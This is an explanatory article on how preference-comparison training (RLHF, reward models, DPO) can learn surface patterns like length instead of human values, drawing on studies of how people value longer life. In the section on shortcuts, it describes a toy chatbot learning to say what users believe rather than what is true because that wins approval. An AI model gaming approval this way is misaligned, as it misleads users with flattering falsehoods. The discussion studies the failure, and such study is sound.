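# Learning complex human values from preference comparisons without learning surface patterns instead

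## Values, preferences and training on comparisons

A language model is first trained to predict text from web pages and books. It can then continue almost any passage, but it may not answer a question. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a raw model that receives a question about the capital of France and goes on to ask about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers turn such a model into an assistant in a second stage, post-training, much of which has relied on preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label from a person, called an annotator, marking the better one. The best-known method that trains on such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

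Preference pairs shape an assistant's manners, but developers also want to use them to teach it what people care about and how they weigh one good thing against another. This is difficult because two responses differ in many ways at once. An annotator may pick a response because it respects a dying woman's wishes, but that response may also be longer, warmer and more neatly formatted, and the label records only that the annotator picked it. A model that reproduces the annotator's choices could have learned to favor respect for a person's wishes, long and neatly formatted responses, or some mixture of these.

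### Why developers collect choices

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but most things people want don't come with a score, so someone has to supply one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how anyone would write it. A rough formula will often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying the person who wanted the egg. The team instead had contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, watch pairs of video clips lasting a second or two, and pick the better clip, which took three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough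 to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which the team saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

People comparing options have to recognise what they want, but they don't have to demonstrate it or express it as a formula. Christiano and colleagues also found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores. Both points apply to text. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different assistants, and asks which is better. There is no factually correct answer, but most readers will have a favourite and would struggle to write a rule that picks it.

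An older argument for the same practice starts from a worry about error. Human values are complex, and even a small mistake in a written statement of them can lead a system that pursues it to bad results, so nobody should expect to produce a good specification by thinking hard. The online essay *What is ambitious value learning?* makes roughly this argument and adds the hope that machine learning, which is good at finding the right hypothesis in a vast space, might find the specification in data about human behaviour. A commenter objected that many different goals fit the same behaviour, that people are inconsistent, and that whoever builds the learner must still specify how to infer what people wanted from what they did, with the same chance of getting it wrong. The essay's author agreed with most of this, and regarded the ambitious version of the project as difficult and probably the wrong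 aim. The complexity of values is a good reason not to rely on written rules, but a much weaker reason to expect that learning from choices will work.

### What a choice leaves out of a value

A value is a standard that a person would endorse on reflection and apply across situations, such as how much additional life is worth and on what conditions. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as one response over another. Lambert warns that reinforcement learning also uses "value" as a technical term for an estimate of future reward, and that papers on RLHF do not always distinguish the two meanings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, and that a ranking therefore lacks much of the content of the value behind it. Someone who knows a person's value can often predict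 the choice, but has to guess at the value when they know only the choice.

Much of the research literature doesn't distinguish values from preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Their sample leans somewhat toward this result because they chose papers that cite four influential works in the human-feedback tradition, but the training methods come from that tradition.

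For example, a 79-year-old woman tells an assistant that she has had two rounds of chemotherapy and may decline the third her oncologist has offered. She asks what the assistant thinks.

Response A is about sixty words of plain prose: "It's a reasonable thing to consider, and the decision is yours. I'd want to know what the third round is likely to give you: how many months, and how you would feel during them. Is there something you hope to be well enough for? If you're worried about how your family will take it, you might talk to them before you decide."

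Response B is about 250 words long. It opens with sympathy and praise for her strength, then lists newer drugs, anti-nausea medicines, support groups, diet and second opinions in bullet points. The next paragraph is about how much her family must want her around. The response ends with the advice that only her oncologist can guide her and that she should not give up.

| What differs | Response A | Response B |
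|---|---|---|
| Value: worth of extra time | Depends on what she wants it for | More is better, without discussion |
| Value: conditions on that time | Central: how she would feel | Present only as side effects to manage |
| Value: authority over the decision | Hers | Her oncologist's |
| Value: effect on others | A reason to talk to her family | A reason to continue |
| Surface: length | About 60 words | About 250 words |
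| Surface: warmth | Level | Effusive |
| Surface: lists | None | Five bullets |
| Surface: referral to a doctor | None | Closing advice |

The last four rows are surface features, which are properties that can predict which response an annotator picks but are not what the value is about in this case. They can still be useful, and Lambert describes style as a large part of what RLHF contributes to a model. One of his illustrations is a pair of replies, one blunt and one warm, that give broadly similar advice to someone who panics before a presentation. People are entitled to want the warm one, but it is a problem when warmth replaces a judgement about how someone should spend her last year.

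The referral is harder to classify than the others. Suggesting that she ask her oncologist how many months the treatment typically adds would help her make her own decision, but a stock referral at the end of a response hands the decision to someone else. The same words can belong to the value in one response and to the surface in another, so searching for the word "doctor" can't tell which is which.

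The value itself is also open to dispute. Some thoughtful people would find Response A too quick to accept that she might stop, and would want the assistant to check first whether exhaustion or low mood is influencing her. This disagreement is about how much extra time is worth and who should judge it. An annotator who holds this view and one who simply likes bullet points may both choose B, and their labels will be identical.

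### From choices to scores

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the process in detail for InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models built on GPT-3, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. In the first step, the team trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations of good responses to about 13,000 prompts. In the second, they generated several responses to each of 33,000 prompts and had contractors rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of four yields six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team then trained a reward model on these pairs. In the third step, they used its scores to train the assistant on 31,000 further prompts without human labels.

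The contractors had not written most of the prompts. Their instructions were to infer what the user wanted and, for the training data, to put helpfulness to the user first. Two contractors who labelled the same pair agreed 72.6% of the time. For a question about a third round of chemotherapy, someone who is not 79 and not ill would have guessed what the writer needed, and more than a quarter of the time a colleague would have chosen differently. For evaluation, the contractors also noted details such as whether a response gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement, but the reward model is not trained on these notes. Developers often discard the strength of a preference as well. Lambert describes an early Anthropic project in which annotators used an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one response to strongly favouring the other, and the developers reduced each answer to a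 binary label before training.

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and a response. To connect those numbers to choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A reward model's scores work like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. If the reward model gives Response A a score of 1.5 and Response B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction.

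Training chooses the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the response the annotator actually chose:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

If A scores one point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. If 100 annotators compare these two responses and 73 choose A, the average loss is lowest when the score difference is almost exactly 1. A smaller difference would predict too small a majority for A, and a larger one would add more loss on the 27 annotators who chose B than it removes on the 73 who chose A. The score difference therefore encodes the share of annotators who picked each response, but not their reasons. Some facts about a value would remain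 undetermined however many comparisons were collected.

The formula also assumes that people choose the better option with some random error, and that they err more often when the options are close. Christiano and colleagues thought even this too generous and assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more fundamentally that human departures from good judgement are often systematic, which a model of noisy choice cannot represent. Because the formula attributes every regular pattern in the choices to the scores, an annotator's consistent preference for longer responses becomes part of the score. The Stanford lecture slides *Whose Preferences?* illustrate the general problem with an example from peer review. An 800-word review may come from expertise or from a light teaching load, so anyone who infers expertise from word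 count will misjudge a reviewer with a heavy teaching load. The slides add that Bradley–Terry assumes the relative odds of choosing two options stay the same when a third is added, although an exceptional third paper can make a decent one look mediocre.

### From scores to behaviour

The policy is the language model that is to become the assistant. In the third step it receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores. Developers do not let it maximise the score alone. The usual objective is

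average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those it began with, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reason for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for text similar to what it trained on, and without a restraint the policy can drift away from such text or collapse into a few high-scoring answers. The reward is only a proxy for what people want, and when training keeps raising it after the responses themselves have stopped getting better, or have begun to get worse, researchers speak of overoptimisation.

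The process works well at producing responses that people prefer. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they also preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues described the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values.

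Rafailov and colleagues found that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rests on a short piece of algebra. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to a response y. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective above has a known form:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the equation for the reward gives

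r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z cheaply, since there are far too many possible responses. But Z depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards. Z cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of the two responses under the new policy and the old one. With σ for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and with A as the chosen response:

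loss = −log σ( β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. With β = 0.1, the odds of Response A against B must become about 22,000 times what they were under the starting model for the policy to imply the same 73% preference for A as before. Because a response consists of many tokens, or small pieces of text, raising the probability of each of 200 tokens by about 5% has roughly this effect.

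Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to six billion parameters, where it matched or beat standard RLHF in sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler implementation, more stable training and a built-in penalty for moving away from the starting model. But DPO changes little about how values are learned, because it uses the same pairs and the same assumption about how people choose. If length explains the choices, the policy learns length directly. There is no separate reward model to examine, although researchers can still calculate the implied reward from the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to each response.

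Developers have since added other steps to these. Lambert describes recipes with many rounds of training that increasingly use rewards a program can verify, such as those for correct answers to mathematics problems. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, still used about a million preference pairs, and the last training stage of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. No program can verify an answer to the woman who may decline chemotherapy, so training for questions like hers still depends on judging which response is better, and another AI model now often makes that judgement. The balance between human and AI judgements is not public for leading systems, and Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of their human preference data and described how they collected it.

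### Two failures that share a name

People use "overfitting" to mean two different problems in learning values from preference comparisons, and the usual test detects only one of them.

The first is memorising the sample. A reward model with billions of parameters can store peculiarities of individual training pairs and get those pairs right without learning anything that applies to new ones. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs into one dataset, their model overfitted in a single pass, because a response from a ranking of nine appeared in eight separate pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. According to Lambert, the standard precaution is to go through the data only once. The standard test is to hold back some pairs from the same source and compare the loss on them with the loss on the training pairs. The gap is wide if the model has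 memorised. Christiano and colleagues held back more than a third of their data for each reward predictor, and adjusted the training to keep the loss on that part between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

The second failure is learning a shortcut, a rule based on a surface feature that fits the training data about as well as the intended rule does. Testing on held-back pairs may not reveal it, as an invented example shows. Suppose annotators apply one standard, whether a response leaves the decision with the person who asked, and apply it correctly in 80% of pairs, with errors unrelated to length. Suppose also that in 90% of pairs the response that meets the standard is the longer one, since careful answers tend to take more words. A reward model that has learned the standard will agree with the labels 80% of the time, and one that has learned to pick the longer response will agree 74%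 of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Held-back pairs from the same pool have the same proportions, so the second model also scores 74% on them, and there is no gap between training and test accuracy to reveal the shortcut. That score could also pass for a good one, because it is close to the rate at which InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another.

If both models judge only pairs like the one about chemotherapy, where the shorter response leaves the decision with her, the first model still agrees with the annotators 80% of the time, but the second model's agreement falls to 20%.

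Ouyang and colleagues tested their reward models on new people, which is a harder test than new pairs. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out contractors, against 72.4% for those in the training data. This is good evidence that the models learned more than the quirks of individuals, but the test can't detect quirks that all the contractors shared. If nearly everyone in the pool favours the longer response, a model that has learned to favour length will also score well on new contractors.

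The shortcut can even do better than the intended rule. The online essay *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* describes a toy chatbot trained on human approval and compares two rules it might learn: to say what is true, and to say what the user believes is true. Neither is much more complicated than the other. The second predicts approval better, because people mark down true statements they think are false and accept false ones they believe. The essay acknowledges that the toy differs from current language models, because its judging component learns from scratch, whereas real models begin with a great deal of human writing that may favour the more human rule. But the argument requires only that annotators make predictable mistakes. If most of them mark down any response that treats refusing chemotherapy as a reasonable choice, a reward model that has learned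 this bias will score higher on held-back pairs than one that has learned to respect a patient's decision, and collecting more pairs from the same people will only make the bias easier to learn.

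## What choices between lives reveal about attitudes to death

We can't judge whether a model has learned how people value additional life without knowing how people do value it. Economists and health researchers have studied this because governments have to decide what a safer road or a new drug is worth. Like the developers of AI assistants, they often ask people to choose between two options. Their experiments have an advantage over ordinary preference pairs because the researchers control how the options differ.

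### Twenty-eight lives with a random ending

Economists often estimate the value of longevity from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. People who take such jobs are not typical, and the method assumes they weigh very small risks of death correctly, although people tend to misjudge such risks. Chandra and Schwartzstein (2025), in *Living Large or Long*, registered a survey that avoids probabilities. Respondents read two complete life stories, each with a stated age at death, and choose the life they would prefer for themselves. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, compared people's choices with those of GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced language model.

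Before language models were in wide use, a research assistant wrote 28 template stories, half about women and half about men. Each story describes a person's work, family, friendships, hobbies, income and cause of death in three to five paragraphs. The team published a sample story to show the format but did not use it in the experiment. It follows a folk musician from Tennessee who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries, and dies of meningitis four days after the diagnosis.

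The team then randomised the age at death (a whole number from 60 to 90), the year of death (2000 to 2019) and the income (two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical figure for the occupation). In a quarter of the pairs, they added a sentence about hardship at work to one of the two stories. In an independently chosen quarter, they added to one story a sentence suggesting good health before the final illness.

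In a survey built this way, the musician would die at 62 for some readers and at 88 for others, while the other details of her life, such as her brothers and her boots, stayed the same. If readers chose her life more often when she died at 88, the additional years would have to be the reason.

The respondents were Americans on Prolific, an online survey platform, in the spring of 2025. Each compared six pairs, and those who returned about four weeks later compared six more, including an exact repeat of one from the first round. The team dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a pair or failed a check for AI-generated answers, which left 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. It then weighted these respondents to resemble the adult population.

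### Agreement with others and with oneself

Two people who read the same pair chose the same life 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. InstructGPT's contractors, who compared chatbot responses, agreed considerably more often. When one person saw the same pair twice, they made the same choice 74% of the time.

These two figures are enough to separate noise from disagreement, given some assumptions. Respondents chose the two stories in a pair about equally often overall, so the correlation between two sets of choices is the share that match minus the share that don't: about 0.22 between two people and 0.49 for one person on two occasions. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that each answer either follows the person's true preference or is random, with some fixed probability n of being random. A person's two answers are linked only if neither is random, which gives

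(1 − n)² = 0.49, so n = 0.30

People therefore behaved as if they answered about 30% of the questions at random. If this randomness were the only source of disagreement, the answers of two different people would also have a correlation of 0.49. The fall from 0.49 to 0.22 must come from real differences in what people want. The team estimates that, with the noise removed, an average of 20% of people prefer the less popular life in a pair. Random answers turn this 80–20 split into 71–29, because 70% of the answers divide 80–20 and the other 30% divide evenly.

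Assuming one noise rate for every person and every pair is convenient but probably wrong. In the kidney allocation experiments discussed below, people wavered mostly when the options were close. The 20% estimate also has a standard error of almost four percentage points. Even so, a substantial minority wants something different from the majority, and more careful labelling would not remove that disagreement.

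### What GPT-5.4 chose

The team gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it to answer as an adult American. It had to answer with a single letter in the direct choice condition, and could work through the comparison first in the reasoned choice condition. Its choices correlated with a person's at 0.33 for direct choice and 0.36 for reasoned choice, compared with 0.22 between two people, so GPT-5.4's choice was a better predictor of which life a person picked than another person's choice was.

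Much of the model's advantage comes from its consistency, so it does not necessarily mean that the model understands people better than they understand one another. Its repeated choices correlated at 0.83 and 0.88. Another person is also a poor guide because they may be in the minority. The team calculates that a model that always correctly inferred the majority's preference and was as consistent as GPT-5.4 would reach about 0.38 or 0.39. They estimate that GPT-5.4 correctly infers the majority preference in 86% of pairs with direct choice and 92% with reasoned choice, though neither figure differs significantly from 100%.

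GPT-5.4 can't have copied its answers from the human survey, because the team queried it before publishing any results. Its answers must have drawn on other text or on its later training. However, it did not predict individual respondents' choices well. The team first gave it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes, including how important it is to live a long life. GPT-5.4 changed many of its choices, but they did not match the respondents' choices meaningfully better.

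### Putting a price on longevity

Agreement about which life is better doesn't establish how much a longer life is worth. For that, the team ran a regression that predicts each choice from the differences between the two stories in log income, log longevity and the other randomised details, with a separate term for everything else in each template. The coefficients measure how strongly choices respond to each detail. They can't be read as values yet, because noise shrinks them. If a fifth of the answers were random, every coefficient would be a fifth smaller. Dividing one coefficient by another removes this problem:

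value of longevity in income terms = longevity coefficient / income coefficient

Since both variables are in logs, the ratio is roughly the percentage of income that a person would trade for a life 1% longer. Abdel Haq and colleagues report GPT-5.4's coefficients as multiples of the human ones, so dividing them in the same way gives the model's valuation as a multiple of the human valuation.

| Relative to people (people = 1) | Direct choice | Reasoned choice |
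|---|---|---|
| Response to income | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Response to longevity | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Response to hardship at work | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Value of longevity in income terms | 1.84 / 1.27 = 1.45 | 2.02 / 0.89 = 2.27 |
| Value of hardship at work in income terms | 0.87 / 1.27 = 0.69 | 1.56 / 0.89 = 1.75 |

With direct choice, GPT-5.4 valued longevity about 45% more highly than people did. This difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from just below the human valuation to about 90% above it, so the data don't show that the two are equal either. With reasoned choice, GPT-5.4 valued longevity more than twice as highly as people did, which is a significant difference. Its valuation of hardship at work did not differ significantly from people's with either kind of choice.

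The model also did well on the non-randomised parts of the stories, such as relationships, careers and ways of dying. The team expressed the value of each of the 28 templates in income terms and compared the human and model figures. A slope of 1 would mean equal valuations on average. The slope was 1.00 for direct choice and 1.28 for reasoned choice, and neither differed significantly from 1.

Reasoned choice was therefore better at predicting people's choices but worse at matching the value they put on longevity. The team suggests that reasoning draws the model towards the most salient features of a story, while trading income against years may depend more on intuition. Their results for older and smaller OpenAI models also show that a model can do better on one measure and worse on the other. GPT-4o's choices had a correlation of 0.28 with people's, and it valued longevity 5% less than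 people did. The reasoning model o3 had a higher correlation, 0.36, but valued longevity 42% more than people did. GPT-4o mini valued it 72% less. A choice counts as correct whenever the model puts the two lives in the right order, and in many pairs a wide range of valuations will produce the same order. Accuracy on held-out pairs, the standard test of a reward model, is therefore a weak check on whether it has learned the right trade-off.

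The regression also contained a term for which story came first. With direct choice, its coefficient was −5.15 times the human one, so GPT-5.4 favoured the position that people tended to avoid, about five times as strongly. With reasoned choice, the effect had the same direction as in people and was 1.68 times as large. The order of two biographies is irrelevant to how anyone wants to live. The team randomised the order and controlled for it, so it shouldn't distort the valuations, but it can still decide an individual answer. In a preliminary test on GPT-4o, reversing the order moved the model's stated probability by about 11 points on average when it was fairly sure of its choice, and by about 28 points when it was close to undecided.

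A different survey suggests how much these trade-offs depend on the question. *For Shorter or Poorer* (Decerf, Sterck and Hoy, 2025) asked 20,000 people in seven middle- and high-income countries about trading poverty against mortality. The typical answers implied that people would spend at most about two years in poverty to gain one more year of life. Living in poverty is a much greater sacrifice than losing up to a third of a normal income, and a learner trained on one of these trade-offs would have to extrapolate a long way to reach the other.

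### When being dead is one of the options

All the protagonists in the life stories live to at least 60, and the readers never have to say whether a life is worse than no life at all. Health economists have to ask this question because they want to compare treatments that prolong life with treatments that improve it, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. Many of them use discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between two descriptions of health. Webb, O'Dwyer and colleagues (2018) point out in *A novel way of anchoring discrete choice experiments valuing EQ-5D* that such choices alone yield values on an arbitrary scale, and that placing dead at 0 takes further information. The Bradley–Terry formula also leaves zero undefined, because adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities it predicts.

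One solution is to add a duration to each description and treat death as a duration of zero. The usual model then multiplies:

value = quality of the health state × time spent in it

Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, interviewed 21 Australian adults about how they made such choices. Almost half preferred some very poor health state to immediate death, but wanted less time in it rather than more. One said they could "soldier on" for a while. The point at which more time in the state became worse ranged from three months to two years.

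No value of quality in the formula can reproduce this pattern. If three months in the state is better than death, its quality must be above zero, so three years must be better still. If three years is worse than three months, its quality must be below zero, so death would be better than three months. A learner that assumes the multiplicative formula has to treat one of the two answers as a mistake, although the person gave sensible reasons for both.

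Most interview participants thought the last few weeks of life mattered because they would have time to say goodbye, put their affairs in order and pass on their computer passwords. These reasons concern dying rather than health, so someone who picks three weeks of illness over immediate death may mainly want to avoid dying suddenly, and place little value on the three weeks of illness. Twenty-one interviews can't establish how common these attitudes are, but they show that people can make the same choice for quite different reasons.

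Respondents also skip some of the information. Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025), in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, studied 1,432 Australians who each made 21 choices between health states described by five attributes: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. They inferred from the choices that only 22% to 28% of respondents took all five into account, depending on how the researchers constructed the pairs. When both options had the same level on two attributes, leaving less to compare, that share rose to between 28% and 54%. But in three of the four designs, the share who seemed to ignore every attribute and choose at random also rose, in one case from 8.5% to 22.9%.

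These percentages are inferred from a statistical model that assumes everyone who considers an attribute gives it the same weight. The model can therefore fail to distinguish a person who thought about anxiety and decided it matters little to them from one who stopped reading before the last line. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that people may ignore an attribute because of a real preference or to simplify a tiring task, and call for models that can tell the two apart. The same ambiguity arises when a reward model is trained on pairs of long responses, where the attributes are not even listed.

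### Lives saved and lives lost

The wording of a choice can reverse which option most people choose. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. A second group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. The options were the same, but 78% of this group took the gamble.

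If all the pairs in a training set used the first wording ("saved"), a reward model would learn that people are cautious with other people's lives, and if they all used the second ("die"), it would learn that people take risks with them. If the set included both wordings, the model could fit the data best by responding to the words "saved" and "die". It would then predict the labels accurately, but few people would, on reflection, endorse a rule that depends on which of two equivalent descriptions they read.

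Descriptions of one's own death raise a similar difficulty. Peasgood and colleagues found that some participants reacted emotionally to particular phrases for dying, which is a problem when the phrasing changes from one choice to the next. Their interviews can't show how many choices would change with the wording, but the possible effect still matters for chatbot data, where one response may say that a patient will die and the other that she will pass away peacefully.

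### Good for society, but not for me

Surveys about life extension suggest that people's views of longer lives depend on whose lives are in question. Freethink's *Who wants to live forever?*, which reviews several of these surveys, concludes that most people support creating life-extending technology but only a minority say they would use it. A 2013 American survey fits this conclusion less neatly. It asked about treatments that would let the average person live to at least 120, and 41% thought the treatments would be good for society while 51% thought they would be bad, according to the national totals quoted in Bet On It's *Life Extension*. The survey also asked people whether they would want the treatments themselves, and the party breakdowns in Pew Research Center's *Radical Life Extension and Views on Other Life Issues* (2013) show small gaps between the two answers. Among Democrats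 and people who lean Democratic, 46% thought the treatments would be good for society and 40% wanted them. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, the figures were 35% and 36%.

More people seem to approve of life extension than want it, but whether a majority approves depends on what the survey asks. A person can approve of letting researchers develop a treatment without expecting it to make society better off. Many people worry about access, for instance. Freethink reports that 79% of respondents in the 2013 survey said everyone who wants such treatments should be able to get them, and two-thirds expected that only the wealthy would.

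People who believe in an afterlife are less likely to want a much longer life for themselves, and a 2017 study that the essay describes found this link unusually strong for social science. An annotator's beliefs about what follows death are an example of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the choice but is not given to the reward model. Two annotators who disagree about a response on life extension may place the same value on a good year of life and differ only in what they believe happens after death.

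Surveys also show the conditions people attach to extra years more clearly than the life stories do. In a survey of 1,000 American adults, 64% said they would accept a shorter life if it guaranteed freedom from physical and mental decline (McKeever, 2026, *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*). But in the life-stories experiment, the sentence about good health had no statistically significant effect on people's choices.

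The experiment doesn't show that people don't care about health. In the sample story about the folk musician, the health sentence says only that she took good care of herself on the road and was seldom ill, a minor detail in a story of several paragraphs. The estimated effect is also so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or several times larger than the estimate. The survey asked about decline directly, although it offered a guarantee that no real treatment could give. GPT-5.4 responded significantly to the health sentence, but the human data are too noisy to determine whether it responded too much.

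### Asking the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) examined how people change their answers to questions about someone else's life. They asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

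When one patient had the clearly stronger claim, participants gave the same answer over 99% of the time. In one of the harder pairs, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited longer. The second would gain twenty years and could work more hours, but was obese and had no dependents. Choices split 53 to 47, and each participant gave their own more frequent answer about 86% of the time. Across the controversial pairs in both studies, participants departed from their usual answer roughly 10% to 18% of the time.

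Someone who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). That is close to the 26% in the life-stories experiment, despite the different task and the shorter gaps between sessions.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. On that kidney pair, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each detail, and used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients were by that person's own standard. The closer the patients were, the less stable the answers. This makes a person's standard harder to learn. Easy cases fit many different standards, so finding out how many years a dependent is worth requires close cases, which people answer least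 consistently.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 404 people, found that participants changed their answers in 6% to 20% of repeated cases. Some appeared to rely on fewer details over time, while others varied without a clear pattern. Models trained to predict the choices had error rates 5% to 16% higher for the least stable participants than for the stable ones, and the errors for the least stable group grew over time.

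If a participant's answers changed because they reflected and now think that a patient's drinking shouldn't count, the later answers are better to learn from. If the answers changed because the participant was tired, the earlier ones may be better. Averaging the earlier and later answers would misrepresent the person in the first case but might help in the second. The labels alone don't reveal why the answers changed, and most preference datasets don't repeat questions, so they don't show whether answers changed at all.

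### What a learner could recover

With enough life-stories data, a learner could estimate how much income American adults would trade, on average, for a longer life when choosing between hypothetical lives that end at 60 or later. Almost 30,000 choices were enough to detect human responses to income, longevity and hardship at work, but not to the other two randomised attributes, good health and year of birth. More choices would sharpen those estimates, and a stronger description of health would probably help more.

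The same data would not reveal an individual's values, because each respondent made at most twelve choices, about 30% of them effectively random, and these had to cover dozens of differences between lives. A single score per story also cannot represent the views of the 20% who prefer the other life.

A learner also could not discover conditions that the choices never tested. For example, the exchange rate between years and income is nearly irrelevant to the 79-year-old woman who may decline a third round of chemotherapy. She needs to know how she would feel during the extra months, whether there is a point after which she would rather not have more of them, and how much having time to say goodbye matters to her. The stories contain almost no information about this. A model fitted to them would probably learn that a longer life is better, which is true of the average choice but may be wrong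 for her.

Even the estimate of the average exchange rate depends on ages at death having been assigned at random. If the assistant who wrote the stories had chosen the ages, she might have given the longest lives to the people with happy marriages and interesting work, and the regression would have attributed some of the appeal of those marriages and jobs to longevity. Developers who collect preference pairs for an AI assistant do not normally assign the content of responses at random, so annotators' choices will likewise be attributed partly to a value and partly to the surface features that tend to accompany it.

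## What pairwise comparisons leave undetermined

Collecting more preference pairs averages out random errors and eventually turns up rare trade-offs. But some facts about a value cannot be determined however many comparisons annotators make. Which facts these are depends on the learner's assumptions about how people choose.

### What unlimited comparisons would settle

The Bradley–Terry model predicts preferences from the difference between two responses' scores, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change its predictions. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so this constant can be different for each prompt. If Response A scores 1.5 and Response B scores 0.5, A may be a good answer or just the less bad of two poor ones. Developers who want an assistant to hold back when all its drafts are poor need information other than comparisons to decide what score is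 too low.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what training does recover. They start from what the data contain, which is the proportion of choices that go each way for each pair. If some set of scores reproduces all these proportions, and the reward model is flexible enough to express it, training on unlimited data will find those proportions. Such scores exist only if every response can have a positive number h for which

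odds of choosing A over B = h(A) / h(B)

holds in every pair that annotators compare. The score is then the logarithm of h. It follows that odds must multiply along a chain. If annotators choose A over B by 3 to 1 and B over C by 2 to 1, they have to choose A over C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Nothing guarantees that real annotators do.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no scores fit the data exactly, training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted proportions, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The scores therefore depend partly on which responses the developers compared.

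Even a reward model that fits the data perfectly may not have learned what people value. The formula holds exactly whenever the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two sources, such as when a developer takes the "good" responses from a strong model and the "bad" ones from a weak model. The score of a response is then the logarithm of how much more likely the strong model is to write it than the weak one. A reward model could therefore fit such data perfectly by learning to tell the two models' writing apart.

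### A majority that loses

The chain of odds can break when annotators differ in ways that the reward model can't observe. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study how such hidden context affects the learned scores. Their definition covers the annotator's identity, information that only the annotator has, labelling instructions that differ between batches of data, and lapses of judgement.

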